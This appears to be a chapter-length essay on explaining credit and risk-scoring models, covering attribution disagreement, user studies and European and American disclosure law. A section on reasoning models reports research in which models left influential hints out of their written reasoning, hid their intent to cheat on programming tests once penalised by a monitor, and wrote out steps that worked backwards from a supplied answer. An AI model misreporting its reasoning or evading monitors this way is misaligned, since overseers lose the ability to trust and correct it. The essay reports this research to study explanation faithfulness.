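Explanations of the same decision can contradict each other even when the model is completely readable and each explanation describes it correctly. The first loan formula adds 10 points for each $1,000 of income and subtracts 50 times the debt share and 15 for each default. The woman the bank refused has an income of $3,000, a debt share of 0.4 and one default. One method ranks features by the size of their slopes, which puts her debt share first (50), then her default (15), then her income (10). Another multiplies each slope by her value for that feature, which puts income first (30), then debt share (20), then the default (15). The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.5, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

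Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often such conflicts arise. They applied six attribution methods to models trained on four datasets. One model, a neural network, predicted COMPAS risk labels from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for some defendants. The slope mostly agreed with a smoothed version of it, and slope times value mostly agreed with Integrated Gradients. But the first two methods disagreed with the other two, much as in the loan example.

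The explanation methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features than on COMPAS, which has seven. They disagreed even more on news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient-based methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

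Newer credit models show the same pattern. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features for a credit-risk model but ranked them differently. LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two attribution methods is correct. Each method rests on choices about what to compare the case with and what it means for a feature to be absent, and different choices define different quantities. They want researchers to report these choices alongside the numbers, and they offer a ten-item checklist for doing so.

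That answers the theoretical puzzle, and the loan example supports it. It helps less in practice, because a checklist is useful only to people who know which question they want answered. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them said they often ran into disagreements between explanations. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either chose between explanations by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

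The ranking may also change because the model has changed. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that when two features carry nearly the same information, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning it ranks every pair of features. For example, retraining can produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the debt ratio. A ranking that is faithful to both models must then change between them, unless it leaves the two features unranked. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

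They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP values and reporting a tie where the models disagree. This is sensible for a researcher who wants to know what matters in the data. But one particular model made the decision about the applicant, and an average over 25 others doesn't describe that model. If the bank retrains its model and the new one relies on different features, a faithful explanation should change.

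### The explainer and the regress

Some philosophers doubt that one program can ever make another transparent. Durán and Jongsma argue that anyone who uses one program to explain another needs a reason to believe the explanation. If the explaining program must also be transparent to be trusted, it needs its own explanation, and so on without end. They think people should trust an algorithm because it is reliable, whether or not anyone can explain it.

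Buijsman separates two worries in this argument. The first is that the explaining program might itself be a black box. That is seldom true, since LIME and SHAP are published procedures that an engineer can follow. The second is that the program might be clear but its explanations might misdescribe the model. Buijsman accepts this worry for methods that imitate a model with a simpler one, as LIME does. But he replies that heatmaps and other measures of feature importance correctly represent part of the model's behaviour, and that counterfactuals correctly identify small changes that would alter the output. These explanations leave the model opaque because they are incomplete, and incompleteness doesn't start a regress.

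The reply works best for counterfactuals, because anyone who can run the model can check one by entering the altered file and seeing whether the decision changes. They don't need to understand how the counterfactual was found. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) tested popular tools and found that the method of Wachter and colleagues produced counterfactuals that passed this check in 89% to 92% of cases, and two others did so in at least 98%. The paper also offers a stronger kind of counterfactual, which guarantees the new decision across a region of inputs instead of at one point. This matters to a borrower because their next raise probably won't match the bank's example exactly. The paper's method for finding these counterfactuals finished on all 3,755 test predictions and generally changed no more features than the ordinary tools did.

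Attributions are harder to defend in this way. "+10 for income" correctly represents part of what model P does, but it represents part of what model Q does equally well, so a reader who wants to know which model the bank uses can't learn that from the attribution. The right standard here is Zerilli's, that an incomplete explanation should help people predict the outputs. Counterfactuals meet this standard for the change they describe, but SHAP mostly failed it in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues. Companies can also deliberately produce misleading explanations, so an auditor should check a company's explanations against the model before relying on them.

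### Asking for a justification instead

Other philosophers think that people who demand explanations are asking for the wrong thing. Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), treats interpretability as a means to other ends, such as evidence that a system's outputs are justified or that it doesn't discriminate. People can often get this evidence in other ways, for instance by testing the outputs or examining the training data. The outcome tests that Gillis proposes for lenders fit this view well, but they would do little for a refused applicant who wants to know what to change.

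Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, draw on the distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which would justify the act. They argue that LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide motivating reasons but provide at most normative ones, because the simple model these methods fit afterwards didn't produce the decision. They conclude that society should ask directly for a justification. In their view, people can trust a model without understanding it if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical case for how its benefits and harms fall on people.

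They give two medical examples. In one, a model predicts when patients will die. An explanation of the prediction would not settle whether a doctor should tell the patient, who may not want to know. In the other, a model decides who receives donated organs, and the main question is whether the distribution is fair. They also compare the review of a model to an appeal, in which the higher court asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether the judge made any legal errors, without trying to discover the judge's true motives.

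Another of their examples seems to me to count against them. They imagine a simple, readable algorithm for allocating organs that weighs all the proper factors but also lowers the chances of any patient who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding isn't sufficient for trust, since people who understood this algorithm would trust it less. But those people would be right to trust it less, and they could only know to do so because they could read the rule. If the same rule were inside a black box, the overall distribution of organs might look fair, and drivers of red sports cars might never find out about the rule.

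Babic and colleagues also point out that people trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works. The philosopher London uses aspirin to make a similar argument, since doctors prescribed it for nearly a century before they knew its mechanism. Buijsman replies that a drug is a treatment and doesn't decide anything. The doctor who prescribes it can still say why this patient should have it, for example because it has helped others with the same symptoms. A model that diagnoses patients or refuses loans takes over part of the role of a doctor or loan officer, from whom people normally expect reasons.

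### Models that write out their reasoning

Many large language models write out their reasoning before they answer. They generate this text in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, even though it reads like a full account.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reports what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had very probably used the hint, so a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The rates were lower on the harder of two sets of questions. Accounts that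 left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

Both models are now much less capable than the best ones, and the percentages may not apply to newer models. The test also can't show that an explanation is complete, because a model may mention the hint but leave out other things that influenced it. But the test needs no access to the model's internals, and a bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications could run a similar one. It could change one detail, such as the applicant's college, and check whether the written reasons mention the college whenever the decision changes.

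Training can make written reasoning less faithful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote that it planned to cheat, so a second model could catch it by reading its reasoning. When the researchers penalised such thoughts during training, the model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. They recommend against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning. A bank that trained its model to give only respectable reasons for refusing loans would run the same risk.

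### Looking at the computation itself

Researchers can sometimes check a model's explanation of its reasoning against what happens inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths whose results combined to give 95. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. When they asked the model how it got the answer, its reply gave the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

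The answer was right and the explanation described a correct way to add, but the network had used a different method. Someone who read only the explanation would have had no reason to doubt it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from text that people had written, while it developed its own method of adding during training.

The researchers also gave the model a cosine problem that it could not compute and told it the answer they had worked out by hand. The model's written steps looked like a normal calculation. But the researchers could see inside the network that the model was working backwards from their answer to choose an intermediate value that would lead to it. On an easier problem, the written steps matched the computation. The internal evidence could therefore distinguish a real derivation from a made-up one when the text looked much the same.

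Such findings are more convincing when researchers also intervene on the model. When Karvonen and Marks neutralised the patterns representing race and sex in hiring models, the gaps in interview rates shrank.

Inspection still gives only a partial view. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation through a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, which doesn't match the original exactly, so an explanation may describe the stand-in rather than the network. They address this mainly by intervening on the original network. They said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and tracing even a short prompt could take a person hours. Each successful trace also describes only one prompt, and the network may handle the next one differently. Finding a path that uses race in one decision proves that the model can use it, but the model may still use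 race when no such path is found.

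## What people can predict and detect when shown inputs or workings

Advocates of input control expect people to understand a model better when it uses a few familiar facts, and advocates of interpretable models expect the same when people can read the model's rule. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested the two ideas separately in four experiments with 3,800 people. They pre-registered the experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses beforehand.

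### Pricing apartments

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, most of them with help from a model. They saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. The model was a weighted sum, like the first loan formula. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model, which used either all eight features or only bathrooms and floor area, and was presented either with the weight on each feature visible or as a black box. The fifth group had no model.

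The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded price for all but one of the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation, not the quality of the advice. The group with two features and hidden weights is closest to what advocates of input control propose.

After ten practice apartments, each person priced twelve more. They first guessed what the model would predict, which tests a looser form of Lipton's simulatability. They then saw the model's price and gave their own estimate. The first ten apartments were ordinary, and people could improve their estimates by staying close to the model's price because the model was more accurate than most of them. The last two were unusual apartments that the model badly overpriced, so people needed to move away from its price to estimate well.

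These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Error in own estimate of the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
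| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing a model's weights helped people predict its output only when it used few features. With two features, seeing the weights cut the average prediction error by $74,000, but with eight, people who saw them made the largest errors of any group. Reducing the number of features from eight to two cut the error by $33,000 when the weights were hidden and by far more when they were visible.

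People shown the clear two-feature model could predict it better, but they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-feature black box, even though on average people would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting the model's price. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

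Both models added $350,000 to the predicted price for each bathroom, regardless of the apartment's size. The researchers made up a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Its two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000, which hardly any buyer would pay for them.

In both experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box did, even though they could see the cause of this mistake and the researchers had expected them to be better at catching it. The other odd apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. For that apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price, but people who saw the weights made less accurate estimates, and people with no model did best.

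In the third experiment, people priced all twelve apartments before the researchers introduced the model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's price *m* from a first estimate *u*₁ to a final one *u*₂:

weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Someone who first says $1 million, sees a model price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5, because they moved halfway to the model's price. People again followed the clear two-feature model no more than the eight-feature black box, but this time seeing the model's weights did not make them worse at correcting its mistakes.

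Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons for the change. The first was information overload. People looking at many weights may not notice that an apartment is strange, but in the third experiment they had already studied it without the model. The second was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess of the model's price when they made their estimate. Those who could see the weights guessed the inflated price more accurately, so they had a higher number to anchor on. Those with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and guessed lower.

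In the fourth experiment, 800 people used only the two-feature model and did not have to guess the price it would predict. Half of them saw a message saying that an apartment's layout was unusual. Without the message, people who saw the weights valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, and people with the black box valued it at $1.32 million. With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

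The gap remained without the guessing step, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain it. The effect of the message is consistent with people having overlooked the layout, but the researchers did not record what people looked at or thought about, and the message may also have worked by reducing their trust in the model. The researchers suggest that designers warn users about unusual cases, ask for their own estimates first, and hide the model's internals until someone asks to see them.

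### From apartments to loans

A bank should be careful about applying these results to its own models. The researchers gave every group practically the same model. This made the comparison fair but excluded one of the main reasons for building a readable model, which is that its developers can find and fix faults before anyone uses it. The participants could overrule the model on individual apartments but couldn't change it, as doctors who read the pneumonia model's asthma term could.

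The hidden model was also just as simple as the visible one. A neural network has thousands of weights, too many to display this way, and the experiments did not test whether some other explanation of such a network would help people do better. They are better evidence of how people treat an opaque model, since participants with the black box had no reason to think it was simple.

The mistakes were also unusually easy to spot. Anyone can see that three bathrooms are too many for a small one-bedroom apartment, but a borrower whose risk the model has misjudged may look ordinary. The participants were members of the public who took part once for a flat fee, whereas a loan officer who sees thousands of files might learn where a model goes wrong, or might stop checking for mistakes.

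### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

Researchers distinguish over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person who accepts all the advice of an accurate system may get good results without being able to tell right advice from wrong.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to forecast hourly bicycle rentals, with a bonus for accuracy. The model was a generalised additive model with six features, and some participants saw its curves. Of those who saw the curves, 63.9% chose to use the model, compared with 60.2% of the others. The two groups' average errors were 108.8 and 115.9 bicycles respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. The curves may still have helped slightly, since the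 researchers calculated that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect an effect this small reliably. Letting people adjust the forecast by up to 50 bicycles had a much clearer effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. The study did not include deliberately odd cases, so it doesn't test the finding about mistakes.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice but no better at overriding wrong advice. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

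The kind of explanation may affect how accurately people decide. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each decided on eight loan applications. Feature-based explanations did not make their decisions more accurate than the other kinds of help. Counterfactuals improved accuracy, although people found them harder to understand. They increased reliance on the system mainly when its predictions were correct, so this study too is better evidence about accepting good advice than about catching errors.

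People can learn something about a model's weaknesses from plots that explain how it works. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), participants who had such plots answered about 48% of questions about the model correctly, compared with 20% expected from guessing. On questions about where the model went wrong, they answered about 33% correctly, compared with 17% expected from guessing. They also made better predictions than the model. However, every participant had the plots, so the study can't show how much the plots contributed.

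### The person decided about

A refused borrower mostly needs to predict what the model would do if her circumstances changed. The apartment experiments suggest she could do this with a short, visible rule but might struggle with a longer one. But she has only one file to consider and can take her time, and with SCHUFA's published points she can look up each value instead of estimating the total.

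A borrower may still misread a rule she can see in full. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, and that designers should ask to whom a model is explainable. They cite an experiment by Bell and colleagues in which people shown a decision tree tended to pick the feature in its first question as the most important, which isn't necessarily right. For example, Model B approves only people with both savings and a steady income. The bank can draw its tree with either question first without changing any decision, but a borrower may conclude that whichever feature comes first matters most.

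The features can also make a rule hard to understand. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts to judge a rule that puts someone in the "bad credit class" if, among other conditions, their checking account is at most 0.16 and the loan amount at most 0.06. A borrower can follow the logic of this rule without knowing how much money 0.16 stands for.

Sokol and Vogt note that people may still be able to read parts of a model that is too large to understand as a whole. With a big decision tree, the bank can show a borrower only the questions that led to her refusal, or use the neighbouring branches to find a change that would have got her the loan. Both explanations would be true of the model but incomplete, so people need to recognise what an explanation leaves out. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tests this by showing people charts of what affected an invented applicant's credit score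 and asking whether a chart contains enough information to answer further questions about the result. A reader of the Shapley values for model B would need this skill, since the values don't show what would happen if the borrower lost her savings.

### The official using the system

In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, and then a version with one of three kinds of explanation. All three kinds raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard's quality, including how trustworthy and comprehensible it seemed. The managers also had to say whether five statements about the dashboard were true, false or impossible to judge from it. Among managers with a medium level of AI knowledge, by their own assessment, adding a summary of the model's ranking criteria reduced the average number of correct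 answers from 2.68 to 2.20, when guessing would give 1.67. Managers with less and with more AI knowledge also did worse with the summary.

Marking the important features helped the managers with the most AI knowledge, whose average rose from 1.98 to 3.35, but that group had started unusually low. Every manager saw the plain dashboard first, so tiredness may explain some of the declines. Still, the managers felt better informed while giving fewer correct answers, which suggests that a bank shouldn't judge its explanations by asking staff whether they like them. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), users of a sleep-diagnosis tool rated transparent predictions easier to check than black-box ones (8.8 against 7.8). One user said the work went faster because they could rely on the AI to have marked everything important, which means they may miss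 whatever the AI misses.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested something close to input control in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some received advice from a model that used gender and nationality, and others from a model that did not. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, warned users of the first model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed how it marked each characteristic. The professionals followed both models equally often.

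The choice of inputs still affected the results. Professionals without a model favoured women, those with the restricted model showed no gender preference, and those with the other model favoured men. The restricted model did not reduce bias by nationality. Removing an input therefore helped somewhat by changing the advice, but telling officials about the input did not make them more cautious. All the professionals with a model also had explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations made a difference. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

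### The auditor

An auditor has more time than an official and is looking for faults in the rule, not deciding one case. In the best example from these studies, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed apartments that their models would badly overprice, and they used the visible weights to design some of them. They could easily see that the models put an unreasonably high value on extra bathrooms when everything else stayed the same. Participants had the same number on their screens, but they were trying to price an apartment rather than make the model fail.

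This is one team's experience with a model it had built, and the team did not measure how much longer the search would have taken with a black box. With only two features, it might not have taken long. Reading the rule would also help an auditor less if the model were as large as Rotterdam's.

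## What courts and regulators ask to be disclosed

A company's own auditor can ask a colleague for a model's weights, but a defendant or a rejected loan applicant usually sees only what the law requires the other side to disclose. Some courts have been satisfied when people could check the facts that went into a score, while others have required an explanation of how the system used those facts.

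### Inputs were enough for Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation.

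Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treats the tool as a trade secret and doesn't reveal how it weighs its factors. In a 1977 death penalty case, a plurality of the US Supreme Court found that a judge violated a defendant's rights by relying on information he had no chance to deny or explain. Loomis argued that a defendant also has no chance to deny or explain a score whose weights are hidden.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), rejected Loomis's argument that he could not check the accuracy of his COMPAS risk scores. It accepted that Loomis could not tell from the scores how COMPAS calculates them. But his report listed 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, including that he had been arrested 12 times, and he could check those answers. He had the same report as the judge and could argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong.

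Checking the answers would have let Loomis find a mistake, but not learn how it had affected his score. If the form had overstated his arrests, he couldn't have shown that correcting the number would lower his risk from high to medium. Northpointe later said that its risk scale uses six inputs, so some of the 21 answers may not have affected his score.

The court had the same difficulty with gender. Both sides knew that COMPAS used it but disagreed about how. Loomis argued that the software treated gender as a factor in predicting crime, while the state argued that it only compared each man with other men. The court upheld the use of gender, reasoning that it makes the predictions more accurate, but did not determine which account was true. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and had received few answers.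 She also called it a mistake for the court to have denied Northpointe's request to file a brief.

The court strictly limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report containing a COMPAS assessment must include a warning that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk. The warning must also state that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

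Loomis lost partly because the trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the judge had given the assessment "little or no weight". The case therefore supports the weak claim only for scores that don't determine the outcome. A bank that automatically refuses everyone who scores below 50 has no independent reasons for its refusals. Even in Loomis's case, the limit on the score's role is hard to enforce, since the judge had named the assessment among the reasons for ruling out probation.

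### Seventeen categories and a secret model

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to link records from different agencies and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law listed 17 categories of data that SyRI could use, including work, taxes, housing, debts and education. The Hague District Court (2020) noted that the list was exhaustive, so the law formally limited the inputs. But the limit was so loose that the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, found it difficult to think of any personal data the list left out.

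The state kept the rest secret, including the risk indicators and the data it used in each project, so that people could not adapt their behaviour. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree. It also said that each indicator carried points, more for less probable ones, and that anyone who scored above a cut-off became a potential hit. A decision tree and a points score are different kinds of model, and the court said it could not assess whether the state had described SyRI correctly.

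The court accepted that fighting fraud justified linking the records. But it ruled that the law violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough. People whom SyRI flagged could hardly defend themselves without knowing how it had reached its result, and the law did not require anyone to tell them they had been flagged. Outsiders could not check for discrimination either. The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the court saw a risk that the model would make biased connections based on low social status or an immigrant background. Analysts reviewed the potential hits, but their method of selection was secret too.

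The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect, according to its summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case, says the government did not appeal.

Critics of input control can cite the SyRI judgment, but it is an imperfect test of their argument. Loomis could see his own answers, whereas people in SyRI's files knew only which categories of data the government was allowed to use. The court also objected to the inputs themselves, finding that the law did too little to limit the data to what was necessary. It did not decide whether other legal safeguards could make up for keeping a model secret.

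### A ten-euro phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian woman, identified in court papers as CK, invoked it after a mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment.

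The agency told CK that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the agency should disclose much more to her, including the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year.

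In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The court reasoned that people can't effectively use their GDPR right to contest such a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. A company can't withhold the explanation because its system is complex.

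The company also can't just send a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. Someone who received Rotterdam's model file, with its 500 decision trees, would have had a complete account of the rule but not the explanation the court required. The court's objection to complexity does not seem to apply to a short formula, such as the first loan formula with its three weights, or to SCHUFA's published points.

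The word "actually" also means that the explanation has to be faithful as well as readable, so a plausible account of some other calculation would not be enough. The court said that if the assessment behind CK's refusal differed from the one the agency had described to her, the agency had to explain the difference.

The court said a national court could find it sufficient, as an explanation, to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For example, the bank could tell the woman it refused that she would have got the loan with a monthly income of $3,500 instead of $3,000. It could find this out by rerunning an opaque model with different incomes, without anyone reading the model's rule.

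This standard is fairly undemanding, and it fits awkwardly with the duty to explain procedure and principles, because two models can work quite differently and still give the same applicant the same counterfactual. But the court referred to the *extent* to which a variation would have changed the result, which may require more than one example, and it left the decision to the national court.

CK had a separate right to check that the agency's data about her was correct, so European law gave her an explanation as well as roughly what Loomis had.

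The two courts also treated trade secrets differently. In Wisconsin, not even the judges saw how COMPAS weighed its factors. Under the European ruling, a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion.

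### The score without each fact

Two months later, a German court gave a much more specific instruction. A series of banks had all refused a woman consumer loans, typically of €2,500 or €3,000. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth ordered a credit agency to list the data behind each score it had sent to the banks and to state what the score would have been without each item. It also awarded the woman €3,000 in damages. The agency already let people challenge and correct their data, but the court distinguished this from letting them challenge the score itself.

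The court anticipated one problem with removing facts one at a time. Suppose a score loses 60 points if a person has missed any payments, and she has missed two. Removing either one leaves her score unchanged, so the agency might tell her that neither mattered. The court therefore ordered the agency to group similar items that make no difference individually and report the score without the whole group.

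Interactions between facts can still mislead an applicant. Model B rewards income and savings only in combination. If she has all three good facts, she scores 100, yet the agency would report losses of 60, 60 and 20 points. Each figure is the number of points she would lose without that one advantage, but the figures are not shares of her total.

The meaning of "without" is also unclear for some facts. The bank can delete a default from the woman's file, which raises her score from 45 to 60, but it can't run the loan formula without an income. Entering zero lowers her score to 15, and entering an average income of 3.5 raises it to 50. The agency would have to choose a substitute value, much as an analyst has to choose a baseline for Shapley values.

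An agency can carry out the order as easily with an opaque model as with a readable one, provided it has kept the model version and data it used at the time.

In late 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden also found SCHUFA's explanation of a credit score inadequate. According to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA had given someone a score of 85.96% without explaining the factors and weights behind it, and a lender then rejected the person's loan application. IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, reports that the court held that abstract or general information is not enough. The court required the data protection authority to step in but let the authority choose how.

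### Who has the right to ask

The GDPR right applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Credit agencies used to argue that they only supply a score and another company makes the decision. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that the score counts as a decision if the other company's action depends heavily on it. Courts have since had to settle what a person needs to prove.

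In Austria, a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score in 2019. A lower court found that a poor score could lead the company to automatically refuse to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments, and it held that the credit agency owed the man an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, overturned that ruling in June because the possibility of such a refusal was not enough and nobody had established that the company had made any such decision about him.

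Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar position on October 21, 2026, but made it easier for claimants to prove that a score was decisive. Four people had sued SCHUFA over its older scores, and an appeal court in Dresden had ordered the bureau to disclose more, including how it weighted its criteria. The federal court sent the cases back because the Dresden court had not checked whether the scores had been decisive for anyone's contract. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), claimants need to show only that SCHUFA sent a company their score and that an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan, came at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA shows otherwise.

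The federal court also found that the information SCHUFA sent the four people in 2023 was inadequate, as Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports. The letters contained tables of scores, ratings and estimated probabilities of payment, and referred the recipients to the internet for more, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026). These results did not show how SCHUFA had calculated them.

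Under these rulings, a woman who plans to apply for a mortgage next year can't yet demand an explanation of her credit score, because nobody has refused her anything. If she is refused, the explanation will come too late to help with that application. But a German law that takes effect on November 20, 2026 requires SCHUFA to explain its calculations transparently whether or not the person has suffered a disadvantage, according to Reuters.

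### Article 86 of the AI Act

A bank might avoid the GDPR right by having an employee make the final decision, as long as the employee doesn't simply follow the score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers this situation too. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

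Under Article 86, the person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This requires more than a list of features, but the article doesn't specify how much the explanation must cover of how the model works. A bank might argue that it has explained the system's role by saying that the applicant scored 45, that the threshold was 50 and that its staff never approve anyone below it, but she would still not know why she scored 45. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so the GDPR will often remain the more useful route for fully automated decisions.

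Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that came into force in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to listed uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, but it depends on the same definition of a high-risk system, so it is uncertain whether a borrower could rely on it before December 2027.

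### Principal reasons in American credit law

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse someone credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the person how to get them. The reasons must be the ones that counted in that person's case, so a list of everything the model considers is not enough. Nor is a statement that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

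The official commentary on the regulation describes two ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The table applies both to the woman with a score of 45, using invented averages:

| Feature | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
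|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 25 | +5 | 35 | −5 |
| Debt share | −20 | −17.5 | −2.5 | −17.5 | −2.5 |
| Past defaults | −15 | −6 | −9 | −6 | −9 |

In the first comparison, the bank would list her default and her debts as the reasons, but not her income. In the second, her income would be the second most important reason. Both lists are acceptable. An extra $500 a month in income would have got her the loan, so a European counterfactual might name the one feature that the first American notice leaves out.

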